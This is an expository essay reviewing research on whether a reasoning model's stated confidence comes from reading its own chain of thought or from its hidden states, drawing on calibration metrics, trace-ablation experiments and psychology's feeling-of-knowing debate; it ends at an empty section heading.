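# Does a Reasoning Model's Stated Confidence Come from Reading Its Own Chain of Thought or from Access to Its Internal States?

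## Reasoning models and the confidence they state

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before its final answer. If a user asks how likely the answer is to be correct, the model can state a figure, such as 85%. In many tests, this stated confidence matches the model's real success rate better than the confidence of comparable models without such training. The source of the figure is less clear. The model may infer it from the reasoning it has just written, as any reader of that text could, or it may draw on information inside the network that the text does not show.

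*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) includes a chain of thought that shows why this question is hard to answer. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a mid-sized reasoning model, was asked which country has the Order of the Elephant as its highest order. It starts with Denmark, then writes "Wait, maybe it's from another country" and considers Britain, Canada, Sweden and Norway. It finds no such order in any of them, returns to Denmark and ends "fairly confident, but I'm not 100% sure". Suppose the model is then given a list of ten confidence grades and picks "highly likely", which stands for a probability between 0.8 and 0.9 and is counted as 85%. Did the model get that 85% from reading its own chain of thought, or from access to its internal states?

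Someone who had only the text might also say 85%, because the hedges are visible in it. But the hedges may themselves result from uncertainty that was already in the network. On a question about who set up the Athenian council of 500, Yoon and colleagues cut the chain of thought off at every point and asked the model for an answer and a confidence. The model always answered Cleisthenes, which is correct, but its confidence rose when a supporting fact appeared in the text, fell when Pericles came up and recovered once the model had ruled him out. We would expect this pattern whether the model reads its confidence from the text or draws it from its internal states, so it doesn't settle the question. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) adds the question of whether a model computes its confidence only when asked, or computes it while answering and retrieves it later.

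### Tokens, hidden states and traces

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given the text so far. After "The Order of the Elephant belongs to", it might give 0.8 to "Denmark", 0.1 to "Sweden" and the remaining 0.1 to all other tokens combined (the figures are invented). The software uses these next-token probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The text doesn't record the probabilities, so "Denmark" looks the same whether its probability was 0.8 or 0.45.

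A language model turns input text into next-token probabilities through many layers of computation. Each layer computes a long vector of numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state at that layer. Attention lets the computation at a later token use information from the hidden states of earlier ones. When the model states its confidence, it can therefore still use information from the hidden states computed as it wrote its answer, while a person reading the output has only the text.

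*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek turned an ordinary language model into one that reasons. DeepSeek used a template that had the model put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. Training rewarded correct final answers in the right format and did not constrain the content of the reasoning. During training, the responses grew longer, and the success rate on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. At one point, the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent. The reward did not score stated confidence, so any skill the model had at stating its confidence was a by-product of this training or came from elsewhere. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the model in the Danish example, is one of several smaller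 models that DeepSeek trained to reason like its large one. Reasoning models have become mainstream since January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

The text that a reasoning model writes on one attempt at a question, before its final answer, is its trace.

### Three confidence signals

Stated confidence is the easiest signal to get because the model only has to be asked for it. Yoon and colleagues prompt the model to reason about the question, assess its own thinking, and then choose one of ten grades from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, ask for a number up to 100 and divide it by 100. Neither method requires access to the model's internal states. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*,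 points out that stated confidence is the only measure available for many widely deployed models.

Researchers who can see the next-token probabilities often use the probability of the answer itself. For an answer made of the tokens $a_1, \dots, a_L$ after a text $x$, this is the product

$$P(a \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(a_l \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{l-1}).$$

The product of the token probabilities shrinks as the answer gets longer, so researchers often use their geometric mean instead. Either way, the score depends surprisingly strongly on $x$. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text before them. The mean score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The ranking of the answers by score also changed, so the effect was more than a change of scale.

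With a reasoning model, $x$ includes the trace, which has usually settled on an answer already. If the trace ends with "so it is Denmark", "Denmark" will get a probability close to 1 whether or not it is right. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) studies this effect in models that take images as well as text. In one example, the model answers 3 inches when the correct answer is 2. The probability of the wrong answer rises as the trace converges on it, and ends higher than it was without a trace. Text-only models also seem to settle on an answer early. In most of the traces that *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) examines, a single sentence takes the model from no clear guess to its final answer, and on average that sentence is nearer the middle of the trace than the end. The answer's probability therefore mainly measures its agreement with the trace's conclusion.

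P(True), a hybrid of these two signals, avoids part of the problem. The researcher shows the model its answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The result is still a token probability, but the token expresses a judgement about the answer.

The remaining signal is agreement. The researcher runs the same question $K$ times, lets chance vary the choice of tokens, and takes the share of runs that end in the most common answer. This share is known as self-consistency. It works well for numbers and multiple-choice letters and badly for free text, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" would count as a disagreement. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, dealt with this by grouping answers by meaning. They sample a set of answers and use a second, smaller model to test each pair: two answers go into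 the same group if each implies the other. Adding up the probabilities $p(s \mid x)$ of the answers $s$ in a group $c$ gives the probability of that meaning, and the semantic entropy is the spread over meanings:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\ln p(c \mid x), \qquad p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x).$$

Their example has three answers to "What is the capital of France?", with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the answers are "Paris", "Rome" and "London", the entropy is 0.94. If they are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", the first two count as one meaning with probability 0.9, and the entropy drops to 0.33. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that a version of semantic entropy that uses only the sampled answers, without their probabilities, does about as well.

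Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between runs doesn't reveal errors the model makes consistently. A model that has learned a popular misconception will repeat it on every run, and the entropy will be zero. Measuring agreement also takes a lot of compute with a reasoning model, since every extra run generates another full trace.

### Measuring confidence against correctness

Take $n$ answers. Answer $i$ has confidence $c_i$ between 0 and 1, and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, usually ten of equal width, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers there:

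$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,acc(B_m) - conf(B_m)\,\bigr|.$$

The Brier score skips the bins and averages the squared distance between each confidence and the outcome:

$$Brier = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2.$$

For both, lower is better. AUROC measures something else. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half:

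$$AUROC = P(c_i > c_j \mid y_i = 1,\, y_j = 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c_i = c_j \mid y_i = 1,\, y_j = 0).$$

A value of 1 means that every correct answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one, and random numbers would score 0.5. Only the order of the confidences affects the value. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how language models monitor themselves, calls this ability to tell right answers from wrong ones "sensitivity", a term from psychology, and distinguishes it from calibration.

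Two invented models show how far calibration and ranking can come apart. Both answer the same ten questions and get the same six right.

| Answer | Correct? | Confidence, Model A | Confidence, Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 2 | yes | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 3 | yes | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 4 | yes | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 5 | no | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 6 | yes | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 7 | yes | 0.40 | 0.85 |
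| 8 | no | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 9 | no | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 10 | no | 0.40 | 0.85 |

Model A gives a confidence of 0.80 to five answers, of which four are correct, and 0.40 to the other five, of which two are correct. Its confidence equals its accuracy in both bins, so its ECE is 0. Model B's confidence is 0.15 too high on the upper five answers and 0.45 too high on the lower five, so its ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.30. The Brier scores are 0.20 for Model A and 0.31 for Model B. AUROC compares each of the 6 correct answers with each of the 4 wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. In both models, the correct answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 2, and the two tie in 10. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or 0.71, for both models.

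Model B's numbers are misleading, but a user who knows its record can correct them by reading 95% as 80% and 85% as 40%. Suppose a Model C reports 60% for every answer. Its ECE on these ten answers is 0, because it is right 60% of the time, but its AUROC is 0.5, and no conversion can make its reports informative about a particular answer. Good calibration is therefore weak evidence that a model has assessed the answer in front of it, since it could achieve the same calibration by always reporting its average score on questions of that type. AUROC is a stricter test, but on a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions, a model can rank its answers fairly well just by giving lower figures to questions that look hard.

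Much like Model B, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a real model without reasoning training, chose the 85% or the 95% grade for more than four fifths of its answers to Yoon and colleagues' trivia questions. The form of the question also affects the ECE. When R1-Distill-Qwen-32B chose among the ten labelled grades on those questions, its ECE was 0.042 and its AUROC 0.782. When it wrote a bare probability instead, its ECE rose to 0.184, while its AUROC was, if anything, slightly better at 0.806. For this reason, Del and colleagues judge their signals by AUROC alone.

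In their comparison on three open reasoning models, stated confidence from a single trace reached an average AUROC of 0.738 on science and engineering tasks, against 0.666 for agreement between two traces. With eight traces, averaged stated confidence reached 0.783 and agreement reached 0.755. Combining both signals from only two traces gave 0.802, higher than either signal alone with eight. Stated confidence therefore carries some information that agreement among a few answers does not, and vice versa. However, stated confidence does not always rank first. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini on 50 hard science questions and found that self-consistency correlated slightly better with correctness than stated confidence did (rank correlations of 0.31 and 0.21), but with so few questions the difference could be noise.

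### Why the source of the number matters

A user who sees 85% needs to know what could make it wrong. If the model infers the figure from its trace, a smooth argument that rests on a false memory will get a high number from the model, as it would from any other reader. A second, cheaper model could then read the trace and supply the confidence, and asking the first would add little. If the figure draws on hidden states, it might stay low even when the trace reads well, which is when it would be most useful. If the model says 85% to most trivia questions out of habit, the figure doesn't show whether its answer about the Order of the Elephant is right. Liu and colleagues give the example of a clinical system that should pass a doubtful case to a doctor. Such a system has to identify individual bad answers, and confidence that is correct only on average won't help it do that.

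A reasoning model's stated confidence may not be an estimate of whether its answer is correct. Kumaran had four reasoning models answer questions from four benchmarks and state their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a fictitious user or say "I don't know". In 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, with a median advantage of 0.16 in AUROC. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence expresses a readiness to commit to the answer. But if a model withholds every answer below some confidence cut-off, its confidence will predict the decision better than it predicts correctness, even if it is an honest estimate of correctness. This could account for part of the gap. To control for it, Kumaran removed whatever the confidence shares with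 the answer-token probability, and the remainder still predicted the decision. In a reasoning model, however, that probability is a poor proxy for the evidence behind an answer. The models could also see their reasoning trace both when they stated their confidence and when they made the decision, so reading the same text twice could link the two as well as a shared internal state could.

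## Reading one's own text or accessing internal states: what separates the two explanations

Under the self-reading explanation, a model infers its confidence from the visible trace, and an outside reader who understood the text equally well could infer the same figure. The internal-access explanation is that the confidence also depends on hidden states, which carry information such a reader lacks. A third, question-based explanation is that the model gives whatever figure suits this type of question, or a habitual one, and that neither the trace nor any doubt about this particular answer has much effect on it.

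One model could do all three to some degree. To find out which matters most in the Danish example, a researcher could show the trace to a different model of similar ability, delete "I'm not 100% sure" from the trace, or remove the trace and ask the original model for its confidence given only the question and answer.

| | Self-reading | Internal access | Question-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model reads the trace | It spots wrong answers about as well as the first model does | It does worse, above all when a wrong answer follows a confident trace | It can predict the first model's figure from the question alone |
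| The researcher edits the hedges | Confidence moves as far as a reader's would | Confidence moves less than a reader's would | Confidence barely moves |
| The researcher removes the trace | The model does no better than a reader of the question and answer | The model keeps some advantage over such a reader | Confidence barely moves |

If the question-based explanation is correct, a model that answers the same question ten times and gets it right six times should be no more confident in the six right answers than in the four wrong ones.

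Cues in the input can also make a model look as if it had inspected itself. Ji-An and colleagues computed labels from the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B and found that the model could learn to predict them from examples. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) had a simple classifier predict some of the same labels using only the initial vectors of the input words, before any layer had processed them. The classifier did as well as the model or better. The model may still have used its hidden states in some special way, but the task did not require it to.

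### The same dispute about people

Psychologists have argued over a similar choice between explanations since the 1960s. Their standard case is the feeling of knowing, in which someone can't recall a name but feels sure they would recognise it. In *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, Hart (1965) reported two experiments, with 22 and 16 participants, in which this feeling predicted fairly well what people would later recognise. Hart attributed the feeling to a process that monitors memory and indicates whether an item is there, so that people don't waste effort searching for something they never learned.

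Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares Hart's monitor to the directory of a computer disk, which lists the files without anyone having to open them. Koriat doubts that people have such a directory and proposes that they just start searching. The feeling of knowing then depends on how much comes to mind and how easily, so a search that goes wrong also makes the feeling inaccurate.

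*Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing* tested this account with general knowledge questions that differed in how readily they brought an answer to mind and in whether those answers were mostly right or mostly wrong. People's feeling of knowing was stronger when an answer came to mind more readily, whether or not they could later recognise the correct one. This feeling predicted recognition on questions that mostly elicit right answers, but its correlation with recognition was zero or negative on questions that mostly elicit wrong ones. This is hard to explain if the feeling comes from a monitor that detects the correct answer directly.

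Hart's monitor corresponds to a strong form of internal access. Koriat's account only partly resembles self-reading. Both involve inference, but the ease with which a name comes to mind is a cue inside the person that an onlooker can't see. Koriat (2000) adds that the inference is implicit, so people notice only the feeling it produces. A language model could likewise infer its confidence from cues in its hidden states without writing the inference down. The internal-access explanation therefore requires only cues that a reader of the text lacks, not a directory.

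Jameson, Nelson and colleagues (1993), in *The Feeling of Another Person's Knowing*, measured how useful such cues are. They asked 106 people general knowledge questions and had them predict which of the unanswered ones they would get right on a multiple-choice test. An observer who had watched each person's attempts made the same prediction, and so did a judge who knew almost nothing about the person. The people themselves predicted best, followed by the observers and then the judges. Both the people's own predictions and the observers' were related to visible behaviour, such as how long someone took to give up and how plausible a wrong answer was. In this experiment, the question, the visible behaviour and something private all seem to have helped. *Predicting others' memory performance* also found, in three later experiments, that people predicted other people's memory better than chance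 but less well than their own.

Psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory is closer to self-reading. It holds that people often work out their own attitudes from their behaviour, much as an outsider would. Greenwald (1975) quotes Bem and McConnell as limiting such inference to cases where internal cues are "weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable". *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which Bem and McConnell had participants write essays against their own views. Those who believed they had freely chosen to do so moved towards the position they had defended. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new attitude as their old one.

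Nisbett and Wilson's own argument is about how people explain their own behaviour. They showed 90 students a documentary, some of them while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on the students' ratings of the film, but 55% of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one rating. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people answer such questions from general theories about what usually influences a judgement. In several other studies, people who had only read a description of the situation made much the same mistakes as the participants. These observers had seen no behaviour, so the closest parallel for a language model is the question-based explanation.

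Nisbett and Wilson infer from the match between participants and observers that there is no need to assume a private source of knowledge, which is weaker than showing that no such source exists. They also accept that people have a little private information. For example, someone who explains that a party was fun because of the guests can at least check that no enemies were there. Their evidence also mainly concerns the causes of judgements, and a person may be wrong about why they believe something but right about how sure they are. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) write in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that Nisbett and Wilson's article may be the most cited in recent consciousness research, but that no experimental programme has continued its work.

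### Three definitions of introspection

Researchers disagree about whether a language model reading its own text would count as introspection. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) use a permissive definition, under which a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report.

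Comșa and Shanahan use the example of temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks from a model's next-token probabilities. They had a Gemini model write a sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth", noted that the sentence was simple and factual, and answered "low". Comșa and Shanahan accept this as introspection because the temperature affected the sentence, which led to the report. They add that the same process could occur in an inner monologue, such as the one a reasoning model writes.

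Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the reading when they wake up. The person correctly says that they have a fever. Their body's state caused the report by way of the reading, but few people would call this introspection. Song and colleagues therefore require that a model learn about its internal states more reliably than an observer without inside knowledge could with the same amount of computation or less. In their tests, models were no better at judging their own sampling temperature than other models were.

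In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) defines introspection by how an internal state leads to the model's description of it, rather than by any advantage the model has in describing itself. The description must be accurate, and it must change if the state changes. The state must influence the description internally, not through text the model has already produced. Finally, the model must represent the state as its own before reporting it, a condition that Lindsey acknowledges is hard to test directly.

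To apply these definitions to confidence, we have to treat "85%" as a report of the network's uncertainty, although it reads as a claim about Denmark. If the network is unsure whether the order is Danish, that uncertainty might lead it to write "Wait, maybe it's from another country", and the model might later infer 85% from this hesitation. If the figure reflects the uncertainty accurately, the report meets Comșa and Shanahan's definition. It fails Song and colleagues' definition, because another model could read the same hesitation with the same amount of computation. It also fails Lindsey's, because the uncertainty influences the figure through the written text.

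A model's stated confidence can meet one of the two stricter definitions without meeting the other. A model might interpret its own hedges better than any other model because it is familiar with its own style, which would give it an advantage over outsiders even though its confidence still came from the text. A model might also draw on its hidden states and end up with a figure no better than a reader's. Comparing a model with an outside reader therefore tests only for an advantage. To test whether the confidence comes from internal states, a researcher has to change the internal state while keeping the text the same, as Lindsey did by adding patterns for known concepts to a model's activations.

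Lindsey's final condition, that a model represent its internal state as such, is stricter than the internal-access explanation requires. Singh and colleagues, who set a similar condition, imagine a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number inside the network passes a threshold. The rule could be reliable, and it uses internal information, but it doesn't represent the network's state as such. A model could turn a weak internal signal into a low stated confidence in an equally simple way. That would be enough for a user who wants to know whether the stated confidence contains any information that the chain of thought doesn't.

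*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) uses the term "strict privileged access" for cases where a model can reliably recover a quantity because its internal states encode it, but an observer who has only the input and output texts cannot. An ordinary language model keeps no private record alongside the text, though the term may suggest one.

### What a reader of the trace lacks

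Almost all current language models are transformers, networks built from layers of attention. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be all the tokens so far, including the instructions, the question, the trace and the answer. Write $h_i^{(\ell)}$ for the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $\ell$. At layer 0, it depends only on the token and its position. Each later layer computes

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = F_\ell\bigl(h_1^{(\ell-1)}, \dots, h_i^{(\ell-1)}\bigr),$$

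where the function $F_\ell$ depends only on the weights, the numbers that the network learned in training. Substituting one layer into the next gives

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = G_\ell(W;\, x_1, \dots, x_i),$$

with $W$ for the weights. Nothing else enters the formula. Chance does affect which token the software picks next, but the pick affects later hidden states only through the token itself.

The software stores some results of the attention layers in a cache instead of recomputing them for every new token. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, point out that the cache, too, depends only on the weights and the tokens. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) states formally that adding one token to the cached state gives the same result as running the whole text again.

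Kocakir and Ugurdag played a guessing game with ChatGPT's voice mode, asking it to think of a five-digit number and score their guesses. In each of five games, it replied that it had chosen a number but gave answers that contradicted one another. A person would remember the number, but if the model doesn't write one down anywhere, even in hidden text, there is no number to remember.

A copy of a model given the same tokens in the same context computes the same hidden states as the original, apart from small rounding differences between machines. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* relies on this. Its experiments collect a model's answers, then insert them into a new prompt that asks for the model's confidence. The hidden states at the answer are the same as if the model had just generated it in that prompt. *Notes on Transformer Consciousness*, an online essay, similarly observes that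 no component of the network operates differently when the model is writing a whole trace than when it is processing a finished one.

Anyone with the weights and the full text can therefore run the model again and find out how probable "Denmark" was, although the trace doesn't show it. *KV-PRM* (2026) argues that the cache holds far more information per position than the text. A second program that has to judge an answer can use the cache directly instead of working everything out from the words. But the cache isn't an independent record, because it can be recomputed from the weights and the text.

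The outside reader, then, lacks the model's weights. Two models could write exactly the same trace about the Order of the Elephant, even if the fact appeared thousands of times in the first model's training data and the second is guessing from the sound of a few Danish names. An outside reader has to give both traces the same confidence. If the two models also state the same confidence, it may come from the text alone. If the first model states 95% and the second 60%, the difference must come from the weights, because the text is the same.

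Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986) distinguish information about you that is private only because nobody else was there from information that is private by necessity, such as how your pain feels to you. They use "privileged access" for the first kind. A model's access to its hidden states is also private only in this first sense, because anyone with a copy of the weights can share it. Comșa and Shanahan worry that any model could take over another's conversation and continue as if it had written the earlier text. This makes no difference if the two models have the same weights, but a model with different weights computes its own hidden states from someone else's words, so it is in the position of an outside reader.

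The argument also makes some tests harder to interpret. If a researcher deletes a hedge from the trace, the model computes new hidden states from the edited text, so its confidence may change even if the internal-access explanation is correct. A change after an edit is evidence for self-reading only if it is about as large as the change in an outside reader's confidence. Removing the whole trace also removes the hidden states the model computed over it, leaving only what the network can compute from the question and the answer.

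Temperature is a poor stand-in for uncertainty. The software applies it to the network's output after the last layer, so it never enters the network, and the model can infer it only from the generated text. Other models can read the same text, so it is unsurprising that a model has no special access to its own temperature. Uncertainty about Denmark is different because the network itself computes the probabilities.

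The most common exception to the argument is text that the reader doesn't see. If a company hides the trace or adds secret instructions, the model has tokens that the reader lacks, and its advantage may come entirely from reading them. Sometimes the model loses the trace as well. Kocakir and Ugurdag cite OpenAI guidance describing conversations in which the system discards reasoning tokens after each turn, although newer interfaces can keep them. If the system has discarded the tokens, a user who asks "how sure are you?" in the next message may get a figure from a model that has neither its trace nor the hidden states that went with it.

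Researchers can also break the link between text and hidden states on purpose. *Latent Introspection* (2026) does this in a model with 32 billion parameters by adding the pattern for a concept to the middle layers while the model processes the opening exchange, then removing the pattern and asking the model about the injection. The words stay the same, so any sign of the concept must come from the altered cached states. The link would also break in a network that passed vectors instead of tokens from one reasoning step to the next, because its visible text would no longer determine its states.

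### Two routes from uncertainty to the report

Call the network's uncertainty about its answer $U$, the trace $T$ and the stated confidence $C$. The uncertainty can reach the report in two ways:

$$U \to C \qquad \text{and} \qquad U \to T \to C.$$

On the direct route, the model states its confidence using hidden states that reflect its uncertainty. On the route through the trace, the uncertainty first makes the model write "wait" or try a second method, and the model later infers its confidence from this text. The network must compute the decision to write "wait" before the word appears, as *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* notes about backtracking in general. The word then becomes part of the input and affects the uncertainty, so this process repeats many times in a long trace.

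Some evidence suggests that a model's internal uncertainty does shape the trace. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that backtracking and sudden realisations usually accompany real changes in the answer the network represents internally. But it also found cases where the internal answer had settled well before the text gave any sign of it. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a model's stated confidence to extract a direction in its hidden states, and finds that this direction also affects when the model commits to an answer during its reasoning. This is consistent with one internal signal influencing both the trace and the stated confidence, but doesn't prove it, because the signal behind the stated confidence may itself have come from reading the text.

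Both explanations involve hidden states, because a model uses them to read any text, including its own chain of thought. Singh and colleagues compare this to judging whether a film review is positive, which a model also does with its hidden states but which nobody calls introspection. Finding a representation of confidence inside the network therefore doesn't rule out that the model gets its stated confidence from reading its own text.

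Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is internally sure of 60 answers, of which 54 are correct, and unsure of 40, of which 20 are correct. It writes "wait" in all 40 unsure cases and in no others. An outside reader who gives lower confidence to every trace with a "wait" gets an AUROC of 0.75, exactly the score the model would get by using its internal uncertainty directly. The reader succeeds because the trace fully expresses that uncertainty, so we can't tell from the scores whether the model's own stated confidence came from reading the trace or from access to its internal states.

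Suppose the model writes "wait" in only 30 of the 40 unsure cases, and half of those 30 answers are correct, as before. The reader counts the other ten as sure answers, and its AUROC falls to 0.69. The model's AUROC would also fall to 0.69 if it relied on its own trace, but would stay at 0.75 if it used the direct route. The two explanations predict different results only when the trace leaves out some of the uncertainty. Even then, a gap between the model and the reader could have other causes. The reader may know less about the subject or be worse at interpreting this model's hedges.

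A model's internal uncertainty may also fail to reach its stated confidence by either route. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) studied a model that forecasts events and trained probes, simple classifiers, on its hidden states. The probes recovered a well-calibrated confidence, but the model's stated probabilities distorted it. Training may close such a gap. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trains reasoning models to state a calibrated probe's scores as their confidence. Although these scores come from inside the network, a model might still learn to match them by using cues in its own chain of thought.

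## How long deliberation changes stated confidence

Reasoning models usually state better-calibrated confidence than ordinary models of the same size and family. The fullest evidence comes from Yoon and colleagues, who compared six reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. For example, they compared R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. TriviaQA and NonambigQA ask for facts. The other four datasets are the maths and non-maths parts of two hard multiple-choice exams, SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro.

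Yoon and colleagues count the reasoning model as better than its ordinary counterpart on every calibration measure in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset. This count is slightly too high, because R1-Distill had a worse ECE than its counterpart on the maths part of MMLU-Pro (0.105 against 0.094). In the preprint's benchmark tables, the figures for the reasoning models QwQ and Qwen3 are also identical to the last digit on every dataset, so one set is probably a copying error. The pattern doesn't depend on those two models, though, since the other four all beat their counterparts on both factual datasets in ECE, Brier score and AUROC.

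Higher accuracy doesn't explain the gain. On NonambigQA, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 answered fewer questions correctly than the ordinary GLM-4 (57% against 64%) but still had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

The improvement in ranking is less certain than the improvement in calibration. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill's ECE was 0.042 and Qwen2.5's was 0.129, but their AUROCs were close, at 0.782 and 0.769. When Yoon and colleagues drew new samples of questions, AUROC varied by about 0.02, so the AUROC difference could be noise. It disappeared when R1-Distill generated its text at the recommended temperature, but with bare probabilities instead of grades, R1-Distill's advantage grew to 0.071.

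The three exceptions that Yoon and colleagues count are all multiple-choice results in which the ordinary model had a higher AUROC than the reasoning model. The ordinary model tended to state 95% confidence when the answer it had worked out was among the options, and to pick the closest option and state 85% when it wasn't. This separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but anyone who read the working could separate them the same way.

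### Confidence over the course of a trace

If deliberation improves confidence, the improvement should grow as the trace gets longer. Yoon and colleagues cut each trace at every 10% of its tokens, from 0% to 100%, and had the model give an answer and a confidence at each point. They used the two factual datasets because accuracy on them changes little when the reasoning stops early. With each further tenth of the trace, R1-Distill's ECE on TriviaQA fell by about 0.007 and its AUROC rose by about 0.008. For GLM-Z1, the changes were 0.016 and 0.026.

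The ordinary models also wrote out their reasoning, but mostly showed no such trend. On NonambigQA, their Brier scores were best before they had written anything. More text alone is therefore not enough to improve calibration. Yoon and colleagues also made reasoning models continue by appending "Wait," to finished traces, but this didn't reliably improve calibration further.

Qwen3 allows a cleaner comparison because the same weights can run with or without long reasoning. In a separate test, which used verbal grades without numbers and isn't affected by the apparent copying error, its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.778 with long reasoning and 0.673 without. Different weights can't explain this gap, but training may have taught the model to state its confidence differently in the two modes.

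Ordinary models can also state their confidence more accurately when they imitate a reasoning model. Yoon and colleagues put three of R1-Distill's traces into the prompt as examples for ordinary models to follow. On TriviaQA, GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796, with almost no change in accuracy.

The published abstract by Yoon and colleagues overstates this experiment by describing it as "fully isolating slow thinking as the source of the calibration gains". The baseline had the models assess their confidence in a second turn, which often worked worse than using one turn. With the examples, GLM-4 still improves a lot on its one-turn result, but Qwen2.5's AUROC on NonambigQA was 0.696, compared with 0.720 in a single turn without them. The examples also contain R1-Distill's hedges, so a model may learn from them to sound less sure as well as to consider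 more alternatives.

### Removing parts of the trace

Yoon and colleagues tested which parts of a trace matter by removing one kind at a time. They had GPT-4.1 delete either the hedging words or the alternatives and backtracking from R1-Distill's traces, and R1-Distill then gave its answer and confidence from the edited text. In another version, they removed the self-assessment of confidence at the end of the trace. R1-Distill rarely assessed its confidence unprompted, so they had inserted a sentence in the original runs to prompt this assessment.

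| Trace | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without self-assessment | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without hedging words | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Explicit reasoning about confidence made little difference to calibration. The model seems to get most of the information it needs to state a sensible confidence level from working on the question.

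Removing the hedging words made calibration worse but ranking better. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill then gave almost all its answers a confidence of either 95% or 65%. The answers at 95% were generally correct, and those at 65% generally weren't. Phrases such as "I think" therefore seem to lower the stated confidence, but the model can separate right answers from wrong ones without them.

It is hard to tell what the reasoning model uses instead, because the edited traces still showed doubt. In the Danish example, GPT-4.1 removed "I'm not 100% sure" but kept the search through Britain, Canada, Sweden and Norway, including the line "Wait, maybe it's from another country". An outside reader could still have noticed that the reasoning model was unsure.

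Removing the alternatives and backtracking worsened calibration the most. The Danish trace was left with only a remark about what orders are, a statement that this one is associated with Denmark, and the answer. With such traces, R1-Distill's ECE on TriviaQA was no better than with no trace. The effect on ranking was weaker. On NonambigQA, AUROC fell by 0.021, compared with 0.031 when the self-assessment was removed.

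These results fit the self-reading explanation, since a reader who no longer sees the rejected alternatives would also become more confident. But Yoon and colleagues didn't measure how much an outside reader's confidence would have changed, so we can't tell whether the results favor self-reading over internal access.

### When more reasoning makes a model overconfident

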